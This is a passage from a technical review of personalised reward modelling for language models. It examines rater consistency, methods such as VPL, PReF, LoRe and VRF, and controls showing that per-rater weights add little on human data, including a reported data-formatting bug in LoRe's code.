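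At face value, a repeat rate of 68% means that even a model with perfect knowledge of these people would correctly predict between 68% and 80% of their choices. With only ten participants, the true repeat rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counted as inconsistent, so a forced choice would probably have produced a higher rate. But the researchers picked pairs with substantial differences, which should be easier to judge consistently than typical pairs.

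The reward model in the same study used one set of weights for everybody. It correctly predicted 72.8% of new participants' strong preferences, which is about the rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences. Fitting weights to each person might still have improved it, because a person's earlier answer is a single noisy sample of their taste, and a model that had learned the taste itself would predict better than that answer does.

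*PRISM-X* brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years, enough for a much larger retest. But they wrote new prompts and judged new models, so the study didn't measure whether they would repeat their original choices.

### Retests of other judgements

Evidence from other tasks is a little better. In their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. People repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so both figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary texts.

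When judging whether a text was offensive, people repeated their own answers 74.4% of the time and agreed with others 68.3% of the time, a gap of 6.1 points. By the formula above, knowing the person could improve predictions by at most 17 points, and might not improve them at all. The gap between repeating one's own answers and agreeing with others was much wider, at 14 points, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which most researchers would consider the more objective task.

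Abercrombie and colleagues suggest interpreting agreement between raters together with each rater's agreement with themselves. Raters who disagree with one another but answer consistently probably have different perspectives. If their own answers are also inconsistent, the item is probably ambiguous or the raters careless. This is the same distinction as between the divided and undecided populations, but it was hard to confirm. Two specialists classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their classifications had no clear relationship to either kind of agreement.

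Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran the largest retest of paired choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as life expectancy and drinking habits. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

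On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, so a model that knew each person's usual answer would be right 80% to 94% of the time. This range is slightly too high because the most common answer in a short series is partly luck. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would match their own most common answer 66% of the time on average. People were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other.

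Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues fitted models to people's choices, the error rate was 5–16% higher for those whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable. Models fitted to the same person's separate sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew, so some of the inconsistency may have been real change in how people decided. For example, some participants seemed to rely on fewer facts in later sessions.

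Two patients described by eight facts are easier to compare than two long chatbot responses, so raters may be less consistent when comparing responses. But judgements of long texts can be stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. However, these were ratings of similarity, not preference, and a one-point change would be enough to reverse a slight preference.

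### Similar items and different presentations

A few datasets contain accidental repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use them in *Position* to argue that many recorded preferences are not genuine. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these cases (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

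Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real opinion to express, and that in 14 the person had formed one on the spot. For example, someone who gave a noncommittal answer 87 points the first time and 54 the second may have found it balanced at first and evasive later. But these 44 cases were selected because the scores differed, so they don't show how often people score identical responses consistently.

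PluriHarms also compared each person's harm ratings for seven pairs of similar prompts, and 36% of the scores differed by at least 15 points. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because in four of the pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

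Inconsistent ratings don't necessarily mean inconsistent choices. A rater in a good mood may score both responses 20 points higher and still prefer the same one. We therefore can't use ratings to work out how often raters would repeat their choices, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items needed to measure this. A developer also couldn't select consistent raters by background, because demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

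Whether people read or hear responses can also change which one they prefer. Broukhim and colleagues had a separate group listen to the PRISM responses instead of reading them. Readers and listeners gave the higher average score to the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. The scores were close on many prompts, and the two groups agreed more often when the scores were further apart. But the switch to audio shifted preferences by different amounts on different prompts. A personal model fitted to written comparisons may therefore work less well for someone who uses a chatbot by voice, although this experiment compared groups and didn't test the same people in both formats.

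### When differences between users help a model learn

A model can approach the highest possible accuracy for a rater only if it learns enough about that rater. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is tightest when each comparison comes from a different rater. The bound concerns how well the training data represent the population. It doesn't guarantee that a model can tell raters apart, which requires repeated choices from each rater. Barreto and colleagues also show that if all raters have identical preferences, letting the model distinguish between them cannot improve its best possible accuracy and generally increases the data it needs.

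Differences between users can also make learning easier. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies reward models that must learn both a set of features shared by all users and the weights each user gives them. If the features are detail and warmth, and every user cares twice as much about detail, their choices reveal only the combined score, 2 × detail + warmth. The system can't work out how much each feature contributes unless another user cares about the two in a different proportion. If the users' weights together cover every direction in the feature space, any error in the learned features will change the predicted choices of at least one user, and enough data will expose it.

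Kang's condition for "user diversity" is weaker because the weights need to cover only the directions in which an error could change which response is best for someone. Kang measures mistakes by regret, the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked response is not the one the user would value most. If the condition holds, the total regret of a simple system that always acts on its current estimates stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When the system learns from a fixed dataset instead, each halving of the permitted regret takes only a fixed number of extra comparisons.

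Kang also proves that if the user diversity condition fails, total regret grows without limit for a broad class of systems, and so describes the condition as both necessary and sufficient. But the necessity result may never apply, because the theorems' other assumptions appear to guarantee user diversity. Those assumptions are that the set of possible models is closed and bounded, and that each user's best response beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. If the condition failed, models could have scores arbitrarily close to the true ones for every user and still recommend the wrong responses. The fixed margin rules this out, because once the scores are close enough, the top response must be the same. Kang's main result for fixed datasets doesn't assume user diversity.

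The positive result still explains how varied users can help a system learn features they share. It applies to a fixed group of users whose choices follow the model exactly, and it doesn't show that a few comparisons per person are enough. In Kang's simulation with ten artificial users, total regret levelled off within the first 200,000 comparisons, or 20,000 per user. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. Even a system that has learned every user's favourite response will mispredict their choices whenever they pick something else.

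## How do reward models learn a separate set of weights for each rater?

Real raters seldom make more than about a hundred comparisons each, so a personalised reward model has to learn mostly from other people's choices. Designs range from those that share only the starting weights across raters to those that share everything except a few numbers fitted to each rater.

### Separate models and rater codes

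Separate reward models for each rater share only the language model that training starts from. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues built such models in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) to compare with their own method, PReF, starting from a version of Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters. When a rater had given 5 to 40 answers, fitting only the final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a score, worked best. Adjusting the rest of the network helped only with 100 answers or more. Even with simulated raters, a separate model needed over 500 comparisons from one rater to reach its full accuracy.

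Using one network for everyone, with the rater's identity as an input, takes much less computation than training a separate network for each rater. Li and colleagues proposed one such method, P-RLHF, in 2024. As Barreto and colleagues describe it, the system learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each rater's ID. It can add a second list computed from text about the rater, such as their age or interests. The language model receives these numbers along with the prompt, as if they were extra words. A new rater has no embedding, so the system uses a generic one along with any text about them. The new rater's comparisons don't affect the prediction.

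### Inferring a rater's tastes from their choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaced the ID with the rater's own comparisons. Their method, VPL, assumes that a hidden list of numbers, z, describes each rater's tastes. A network called an encoder processes a few of the rater's comparisons and produces a normal distribution over z, which is wider when the rater's tastes are less certain. Another network combines a response with a value of z drawn from this distribution and gives the response a score. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

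average log P(choice | z) − KL(rater's distribution, standard distribution)

The term on the left is the log-likelihood of the rater's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Subtracting it pulls every rater's distribution toward the same standard distribution, which is a form of shrinkage. The model needs no further training for a new rater, because the encoder can process their comparisons in a fraction of a second.

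The KL term can be too strong. If a few comparisons improve the log-likelihood by less than the KL penalty, the encoder learns to produce the same distribution for every rater, and the model becomes a pooled one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) cites research from the same year that found this problem in VPL when raters give little feedback.

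### Groups and ideal points

A mixture of reward models fits one model to each group of raters. With two models, for example, the system assigns each rater to the model that makes their choices more probable. It then refits each model to the pooled choices of its raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. For a new rater, the system only has to learn which group they belong to.

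Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried a version of this on TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They learned an embedding for each of 21 raters, used the embeddings to divide the raters into two groups and trained a reward model for each group. Held-out accuracy was 53.2% in one group and 52.7% in the other, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the groups may not reflect real differences in taste. The similarities between raters' embeddings may also be due to chance. Each embedding has eight numbers, and the most similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.80 (on a scale from −1 to 1), but 21 random lists of eight numbers would contain about one pair that similar.

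Chen and colleagues' PAL, also from 2024, uses a theory that the psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950. The theory assumes that each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closest to it. If responses have detail levels of 1, 3 and 5, a rater whose ideal is 3 likes the middle one best. A single weight on detail can't represent this rater, because it always ranks either the most or the least detailed response first.

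The ideal-point model is nevertheless close to a weighted sum. Suppose the score is minus the squared distance between a response's feature f and the rater's ideal i. The difference in scores between A and B is then

2i × (f(A) − f(B)) − (f(A)² − f(B)²)

because i² cancels. This is a personal weight of 2i on the feature and a weight of −1 on its square, which is the same for all raters. A model with personal weights could represent the same tastes if its features included the square.

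To limit how much it has to learn about each rater, PAL builds every ideal point as a weighted average of a few prototypes that all raters share. As Barreto and colleagues note, PAL therefore can't represent a rater whose ideal lies outside the range of the prototypes. If the prototypes have detail levels of 2 and 5, for example, PAL can't represent a rater whose ideal is 7.

### Personal weights on shared features

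In 2025 three groups of researchers separately proposed nearly the same design, in which raters share a set of features and differ only in how they weight them. Barreto and colleagues call it a reward-feature model, Shenfeld and colleagues call it PReF, and Bose and colleagues call it LoRe. Eldagla and colleagues write the reward as a product of three parts:

reward = embedding × shared basis × personal weights

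A language model represents a prompt and response as a list of numbers, called the embedding. A table called the basis converts the embedding into a few features, and the rater's weights combine those features into a score.

Suppose each embedding has three numbers, and response A's embedding minus response B's is (1, −0.5, 2). The basis has two columns, (1, 0, 0.5) for detail and (0, 1, −0.5) for warmth. Multiplying each column by the embedding difference entry by entry and summing the products gives 2 for detail and −1.5 for warmth, the same differences as in the earlier example. A rater with a weight of 1 on detail and 0.5 on warmth therefore has a reward difference of 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 1.25.

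The order of multiplication doesn't matter. Combining the columns with this rater's weights first gives (1, 0.5, 0.25), the rater's own direction in the space of embeddings. Multiplying this direction by the difference between the responses again gives 1.25. The basis therefore restricts each rater's direction to combinations of a few shared directions.

The restriction reduces the number of parameters. Eldagla and colleagues use embeddings of 4,096 numbers and, in their main setting, a basis of eight columns. Learning a separate, unrestricted direction for each of the 1,029 PRISM raters in their training data would take 4.2 million parameters. The basis takes 32,768 parameters and the personal weights take eight per rater, for a total of 41,000.

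PRISM raters give very few comparisons from which to estimate these weights. The median rater has 15 in Eldagla and colleagues' test set, and Lee and colleagues train on an average of nine per rater. With 4,096 weights, some setting will perfectly reproduce any 15 answers, even if the rater answered at random, as long as no comparison is a linear combination of the others. A model with eight weights per rater is much safer but still needs shrinkage, because it can also overfit. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that eight weights can perfectly reproduce 60% of all possible sets of 15 answers, compared with less than 1% for three weights.

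A small basis may also have no column that represents something a rater cares about, and no number of comparisons from that rater will correct the resulting error. In PReF's tests on simulated raters with 40 answers each, adding features beyond the sixth brought little further improvement.

LoRe further requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. A single column would therefore give every rater the same reward, and two raters with opposite tastes need two columns that point in opposite directions. The weights also can't make one rater more decisive than another, because they can't all grow together. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so one column can represent both people who like a feature and people who dislike it.

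The individual columns have no fixed meaning. Doubling a column and halving every rater's weight on it leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does replacing two columns with two different mixtures of them, if the weights change to match. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different features but the same rewards. Each rater's combined direction, which is the sum of the columns weighted by that rater's weights, stays the same under these changes, so it is a better basis for interpreting the model than the columns are.

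### Training the basis and fitting a new rater

Training adjusts the basis and all the raters' weights together to maximise the log-likelihood of everyone's choices. Eldagla and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and learn only the basis and the weights. Barreto and colleagues also adjust the language model, which then produces the features directly.

Learning the features and weights together is difficult because the best choice of each depends on the other. Training can get stuck in a poor combination, and different random starting values can lead to very different results. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore begin with a table that has a row for each rater, a column for each pair of responses and the rater's choice in each cell. They use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the few patterns that best reproduce the table, and these patterns provide starting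 values for the features and weights. Without this step, results varied much more from run to run, especially for new raters.

The table is useful only if many raters judge the same pairs, which rarely happens in PRISM. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had the language model GPT-4o simulate PRISM participants from their real profiles, so the "PRISM" results they report are for simulated raters.

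After training, the developer freezes the features. Fitting a new rater is then an ordinary logistic regression with a few unknown weights, which can't get stuck in an inferior solution. PReF adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which pulls them toward zero. Weights of zero give every response the same score, so the penalty pulls the fit toward a rater with no preferences rather than toward the average rater. After one comparison, the fitted weights are proportional to the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. If someone picks a long, formal answer over a short, casual one, the model predicts that they like length and formality, however rare that taste is. Eldagla and colleagues instead penalise each rater's deviation from the common weights, so a rater with little data gets nearly the average rater's reward.

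Barreto and colleagues' results suggest that it matters whether a method pulls a new rater's weights toward the average. Their method has no term that does this. Its accuracy was 54.8%, 57.5% and 58.9% with one, three and five comparisons from each new simulated rater. A pooled model, which needed no comparisons from the new rater, reached 62.6%. With ten comparisons, the personal weights did better than the pooled model, reaching 70.5%.

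A developer can also learn more from each comparison by choosing which responses the rater compares. PReF tracks how much information the rater's answers have given about each combination of features, with each comparison contributing p(1 − p), as in the calculation of sampling variance. It then generates two responses that differ mainly in the combination about which the answers have given the least information. With simulated raters, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

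### More raters or more comparisons from each?

The features come from the training raters, so they may not suit other people. Barreto and colleagues' bound on this problem has a simple form. Suppose m raters make n comparisons each. A model's average error on these comparisons differs from its average error over the whole population by at most

[g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))] / 3m

with probability 1 − δ, where g is the natural logarithm of 2/δ. The error here is the negative log score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. W is the variance of the error from one comparison to another by the same rater. B is the variance of the average error from one rater to another, and is large if the model suits some people much better than others.

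More comparisons from each rater reduce W/n but don't affect B, so as n grows, the bound approaches its value at W/n = 0. More raters reduce the whole expression toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m. The table shows the bound for W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and a probability of 95%.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.150 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
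| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |

Starting from 100 raters with ten comparisons each, collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same people hardly changes the bound, while recruiting ten times as many people cuts it by three quarters. The bound gives only the worst case, but in general, more comparisons from the same people can help only so much because they don't make the sample of the population larger.

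The formula applies to a model fixed in advance. For a model chosen because it fits the training data, Barreto and colleagues prove a similar bound that also grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced. A personalised model therefore generally needs more data than a pooled one, though the logarithm grows slowly.

In the simulations, accuracy on new raters improved as the number of training raters rose from 20 to 100. Each rater gave about the same number of comparisons, so the total also rose about fivefold. The experiment therefore shows that adding raters helps when it also adds data, but it doesn't show that spreading a fixed number of comparisons over more raters is better.

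A dataset for this kind of model should therefore have as many raters as the budget allows, with each giving enough comparisons to estimate their weights and a few more for testing. PReF's starting procedure also requires many raters to judge the same pairs. TL;DR has too few raters and PRISM has too few comparisons per rater. Community Alignment comes closer to meeting these requirements.

### Weights with a measure of uncertainty

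Lee and colleagues combine VPL's encoder with shared features in a method called variational reward factorization (VRF). They argue that earlier methods estimate each rater's weights in isolation and treat the result as exact, even when it is based on three comparisons.

VRF's encoder turns each of a rater's comparisons into a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. VRF then combines these into one distribution for the rater by averaging the means, counting those with a small variance more heavily. Each shared feature also has a distribution in the same space, and features whose distributions are closer to the rater's get more weight. The weights are positive and add up to one, as in LoRe. Like VPL, VRF needs no separate fitting for a new rater.

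The variance of the rater's distribution is 1 divided by the sum of 1/variance over the comparisons, so it shrinks with every added comparison, even if the comparisons conflict. Lee and colleagues present this variance as a measure of both scarce data and mixed tastes, but it can reflect mixed tastes only if the encoder has given the individual comparisons a large variance. The encoder processes each comparison separately, so it cannot detect that two of them conflict.

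Another part of the method reduces the model's confidence when the features disagree. Let μ be the weighted average of the differences in features between two responses, and s² their weighted variance. The probability of choosing A is the logistic function of

μ / √(1 + πs²/8)

Suppose a rater gives equal weight to two features, one favouring A by 3 and the other favouring B by 1. Then μ is 1 and s² is 4, and the adjustment lowers the predicted probability that the rater chooses A from 0.73 to 0.65. Like multiplying the score by a positive constant, it can't change the predicted winner, so it can improve accuracy only by changing what the model learns during training.

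### Reported gains with simulated and human raters

The table compares the reported accuracy of personalised models with that of pooled models trained on the same data. The third column gives the number of comparisons the system used at test time to learn about each rater.

| Method and data | Raters in the test | Comparisons per rater | Pooled | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL, UltraFeedback | 2 simulated | 2–8 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
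| VPL, UltraFeedback | 4 simulated | 2–8 | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Reward features, UltraFeedback | 500 new, simulated | 10 | 62.6% | 70.5% |
| Reward features, UltraFeedback | 500 new, simulated | 30 | 62.6% | 76.6% |
| VRF, PersonalLLM | 1,000 new, simulated | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| VRF, TL;DR | 20 new, human | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| VRF, PRISM | 623 new, human | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% |

The gains range from about 5 to 25 percentage points with simulated raters, but are 2 points or less with human raters. The simulations favoured personalisation in several ways.

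In the test with two raters, Poddar and colleagues had one rater always choose the more helpful response and the other always choose the more honest one, according to scores supplied with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot responses. They removed the pairs on which the two agreed, so a pooled model could do no better than chance, and a single answer was enough to tell which rater was which. Both raters also appeared in the training data. The test therefore measured whether the system could recognise a known type, not whether it could learn a new person's tastes. (Barreto and colleagues got almost the same accuracy as VPL on the version with four raters.)

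Barreto and colleagues' own test was harder, because the 500 test raters were new. Each one liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs. The raters always chose the response with the higher total, so a perfect model could have reached 100%. The system learned its features from 60 other simulated raters, who each supplied about 3,200 comparisons during training, several hundred times as many as Lee and colleagues had from each PRISM rater.

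The same experiment tested whether the features have to come from a model that distinguishes between raters. Fitting personal weights to a pooled model's features gave 62.9%, hardly better than the pooled model alone. Barreto and colleagues conclude that a pooled model doesn't learn features that capture differences between people. But the version with pooled features had 1,024 weights to estimate from ten comparisons, while their own method had 32, so overfitting may explain part of the gap between the two.

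The researchers also used existing reward models as raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. They left out one model at a time and fitted its weights to 50 of its comparisons. The personalised model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. These raters are more realistic because their developers trained them on human preferences, but each represents the average taste of many people. The researchers also kept only the pairs on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority.

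Shenfeld and colleagues report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model gives the first response a higher chance of winning in a random pair where the rater chose it than in a random pair where the rater chose the second response. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. With fewer than ten answers from each new rater, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than a pooled model's. One test used 84 simulated raters who each had two traits, such as liking formal or humorous responses, and the other used the simulated PRISM participants. A separate model for each rater needed 25 or 30 times as many answers as PReF to reach the same AUC (the paper gives both figures). This comparison counts only the new rater's answers, and PReF first needs thousands of choices from other raters to learn the features.

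PReF's only test with people was a study of 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students in science and engineering. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of responses so that the system could fit their weights, then chose between a standard GPT-4o response and a personalised revision for 15 more prompts. The personalised responses won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This win rate measures whether volunteers preferred the revised text, not whether the model predicted their choices. The study didn't include responses revised for the average volunteer, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from personal weights rather than from changes most volunteers would have liked.

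That leaves Lee and colleagues with the main evidence on human choices. On PRISM, VRF improved on the pooled model by 2.1 points for raters in the training data and 1.4 points for new ones. The other personalised methods they tested on PRISM mostly scored within a point of the pooled model. (The higher accuracies that Bose and colleagues published for LoRe resulted from a bug in preparing the data, according to Eldagla and colleagues.)

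VRF also gave better probabilities. On PRISM its log score was −0.635. The pooled model scored −0.686, barely better than a coin toss, because it was overconfident. Part of VRF's gain was possible without personalisation, since a pooled model with the same 60% accuracy would have scored −0.673 by giving its predicted choice a probability of 0.6 every time. On TL;DR with 150 training comparisons per rater, both models scored worse than a coin toss, at −0.720 for VRF and −0.728 for the pooled model.

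It is unclear how much of VRF's higher accuracy comes from knowing the rater. Replacing its adjusted loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowered its accuracy on PRISM from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled model's, although it still had the same comparisons from each rater. For new PRISM raters, VRF's lead over the best competing method was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one comparison from each rater. One comparison can reveal very little about a person's weights on 12 features, so most of that lead probably came from better shared features.

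## Do the personal weights improve prediction when tested on their own?

Training a personalised reward model on a new dataset gives each rater personal weights, and the model's shared part also learns what people in that dataset generally prefer. Either change could make the trained model more accurate than the base model it started from. Suppose the base model predicts 60% of held-out choices correctly and the personalised model predicts 66%. If a pooled model trained on the same choices without personal weights also reaches 66%, the personal weights have not improved accuracy.

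Even when a model with personal weights predicts better than a pooled model, the weights may not be the reason, because the two models may also differ in their shared features or in how well they avoid overfitting. Testing the weights on their own requires holding everything else fixed.

### Isolating the personal part

The simplest control is to set every rater's deviation from the common weights to zero after training and test the model again on the same held-out choices. Any drop in accuracy measures how much those deviations contributed.

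This control can exaggerate how much the personal weights contribute, because the shared part of the model was trained with them in place. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured a similar bias in a model that sorts news articles into 15 categories using six articles from a person's history. Hiding the history from the trained model lowered its accuracy from 79.4% to 74.5%. But a model trained without any history reached 77.1%, so the history added 2.3 points, about half the drop caused by hiding it.

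Another control scores each rater's choices with a different rater's weights. If a rater's own weights do no better than a stranger's, they contain no useful information about that rater. If they do better, they may still be worse than the average weights. In the earlier example of a taste for detail, t was the variance of the true taste across raters and V was the noise in one rater's estimate. Without shrinkage, the average squared errors are:

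- V for the rater's own estimate
- t for the population average
- V + 2t for a stranger's estimate

With t = 0.25 and four choices per rater, these errors come to 1 for the rater's own weights, 0.25 for the average weights and 1.5 for a stranger's, so the rater's own weights beat a stranger's but the average beats both. With ideal shrinkage towards the average, the rater's own weights beat the average by t²/(t + V), and a stranger's weights do worse than the average by the same amount. The gap between the rater's own weights and a stranger's is then twice the benefit of personalising.

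Swapping can also change the subject matter. When Romanova and colleagues replaced a person's history with a random other person's, accuracy fell by 10.1 points. Most of this loss came from topics: giving the model only the six articles' category labels reproduced 86% of it. When they instead used an artificial history, built from other people's articles in the same categories and with similar wording, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. PRISM has the same problem because participants wrote their own prompts. Weights fitted to someone who asked about religion may predict a programmer's choices badly even if the two have the same tastes.

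*Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about recommender systems. It tests personalisation by shuffling the weights among users who are about equally active. It found that a loss of accuracy after shuffling is necessary but not sufficient to show personalisation, because some designs produce a loss for architectural reasons.

If the controls show no benefit, the method may have been too weak to detect one. Researchers can check this by adding a known preference to the data and seeing whether the method recovers it. The test then has to hold out whole prompts, because any leak from the training data would help the trained model but not the untrained base model.

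### Reward Basis Decomposition on human choices

Eldagla and colleagues applied these controls to human raters. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, makes it easy to set the personal deviations to zero. They used embeddings from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, without changing the model.

They selected 200 raters from Community Alignment who each had at least 50 usable comparisons in English, with a median of 225. They held out 20% of conversation turns for choosing settings and another 20% for the test, and trained models with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 shared features.

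The base model correctly predicted 63.97% of the held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition added 3.0 percentage points, all from the shared direction. The personal terms lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, a net loss of about six correct predictions on a test set of 9,010 comparisons. The spread between runs was 0.19 points.

The spread between runs doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of choices. If the personal terms changed the predicted winner in 5% of the comparisons, their contribution would have a standard error of about 0.24 points from sampling, so a true gain of a few tenths of a point could have gone unnoticed. A gain of 1.4 points, which Lee and colleagues reported for new PRISM raters, probably would have shown.

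Heavy shrinkage could have hidden a benefit, so Eldagla and colleagues tried nine strengths of the penalty on personal deviations, including zero. The personal weights' contribution was within the noise at every strength, and with no penalty it was −0.12 ± 0.24 points. Having too few comparisons per rater could also have hidden a benefit, but there was no gain among the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

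The pooled average includes the models with one feature, but these are a weak test of personalisation. With only one feature, a personal weight just scales the scores, so it could change the predicted winners only in the 13 of 1,000 fits where it was negative. The models with more features did not have this restriction, and they showed no benefit from personal weights either.

For new raters, the researchers trained the shared part on 140 people, froze it, and fitted personal deviations for the other 60. The base model's accuracy on these 60 was 63.76%.

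| Comparisons from each new rater | Shared direction alone | With personal deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.64% | 65.40% | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 66.64% | 65.50% | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.64% | 66.30% | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 66.64% | 66.11% | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

Personal weights never improved prediction. They may have worsened it at five comparisons, but the drop is no larger than the variation across the three runs. A drop would be expected if the penalty was too weak for so little data.

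The shared direction, by contrast, worked about as well for new raters as for those in the training data. The researchers also divided 941 raters into two halves and fitted a direction to each. One half's direction predicted 66.97% of the other half's held-out choices, almost as many as the 67.17% predicted by the other half's own direction.

On PRISM, the shared direction raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, and a rater's own direction did no better than another rater's. The shared direction was partly specific to the dataset. A direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, below the base model's 63.6%.

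The shared gain may be slightly inflated on Community Alignment, because when a turn from one rater's conversation is held out, the training data may still include other raters' judgments of the same responses.

### Could the method have missed real preferences?

To test whether their method could find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated raters who liked some traits of a response, such as confidence or elaborate formatting, and disliked others. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, and every rater judged responses from this pool. If each rater had judged responses tailored to them, a single shared direction could have succeeded just by detecting the tailoring.

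On one split of these data, the base model predicted 48% of held-out choices, a single shared direction predicted 52%, and each rater's own direction predicted 91%. Over four runs, a rater's own direction was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another rater's. On both human datasets, the difference was about zero.

But the planted differences were simpler than they appear. The method reached 89.0% with only one shared feature. With one feature, the model can vary only the sign of each rater's weight, so nearly all of the predictable disagreement depended on which of two opposing camps a rater belonged to. LoRe, which doesn't allow negative weights, scored 50.9% with one feature and 88.8% with two. Human raters may instead differ in many small ways.

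The researchers also planted preferences in PRISM's embeddings. They chose a direction, removed the existing preferences along it, and made one group of raters favour it and another oppose it. With 15 comparisons per rater, a rater's own direction predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for one direction fitted to everyone. So 15 comparisons can be enough to find a personal preference.

But the planted preference was very strong. The weakest one the researchers tested was half the typical distance between two responses' embeddings. If the differences between responses were spread evenly over the embeddings' 4,096 dimensions, two responses would typically differ along any one direction by 1/64 of that distance. The weakest planted preference was about 32 times as large as that difference.

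In both tests, the planted preferences were also exact straight-line directions in the embedding space, so the tests can't show whether the embeddings contain what real people disagree about. The base model learned its embeddings to give each response one score for all raters, and it may have discarded some of that information, as Barreto and colleagues' simulations suggest.

Eldagla and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these data. They used one frozen base model and two datasets, and considered only linear directions. They also measured accuracy rather than the log score. Personal terms might have improved the probabilities without changing the predicted winners, as they did in Raj's work.

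### The error in LoRe's released code

The null result on PRISM conflicts with the results Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe. They reported 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model and 58.0% for the base model. They also reported the same accuracy for new raters as for raters in the training data, even though the new raters had supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average.

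While preparing to use LoRe as a comparison, Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in its released code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the language model with square brackets, quotation marks and commas around them. A model could identify the rejected response from this punctuation alone, in both the training and test data.

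With this error, the released code predicted about 98% of held-out choices correctly. After the researchers formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, about the same as the base model's. They also dropped 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because these had no rejected response. The original code had put an empty pair of brackets in place of the missing text.

The code also used the wrong reference direction. It was supposed to use the base model's scoring layer, but it failed to load that layer and used a column from an unrelated internal layer instead. This error affected both the base model's reported accuracy and LoRe's optional penalty for departing from the base model.

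It isn't clear exactly how the formatting error produced the published 71.0%, since the released code gave 98%. The error alone doesn't explain why LoRe scored 8.5 points higher than a pooled model, because a pooled model trained on the same text could also have used the brackets. According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team indicated in private correspondence that the error had affected its published figures. The team appears not to have responded publicly, and the published 71.0% shouldn't count as evidence for personalisation.

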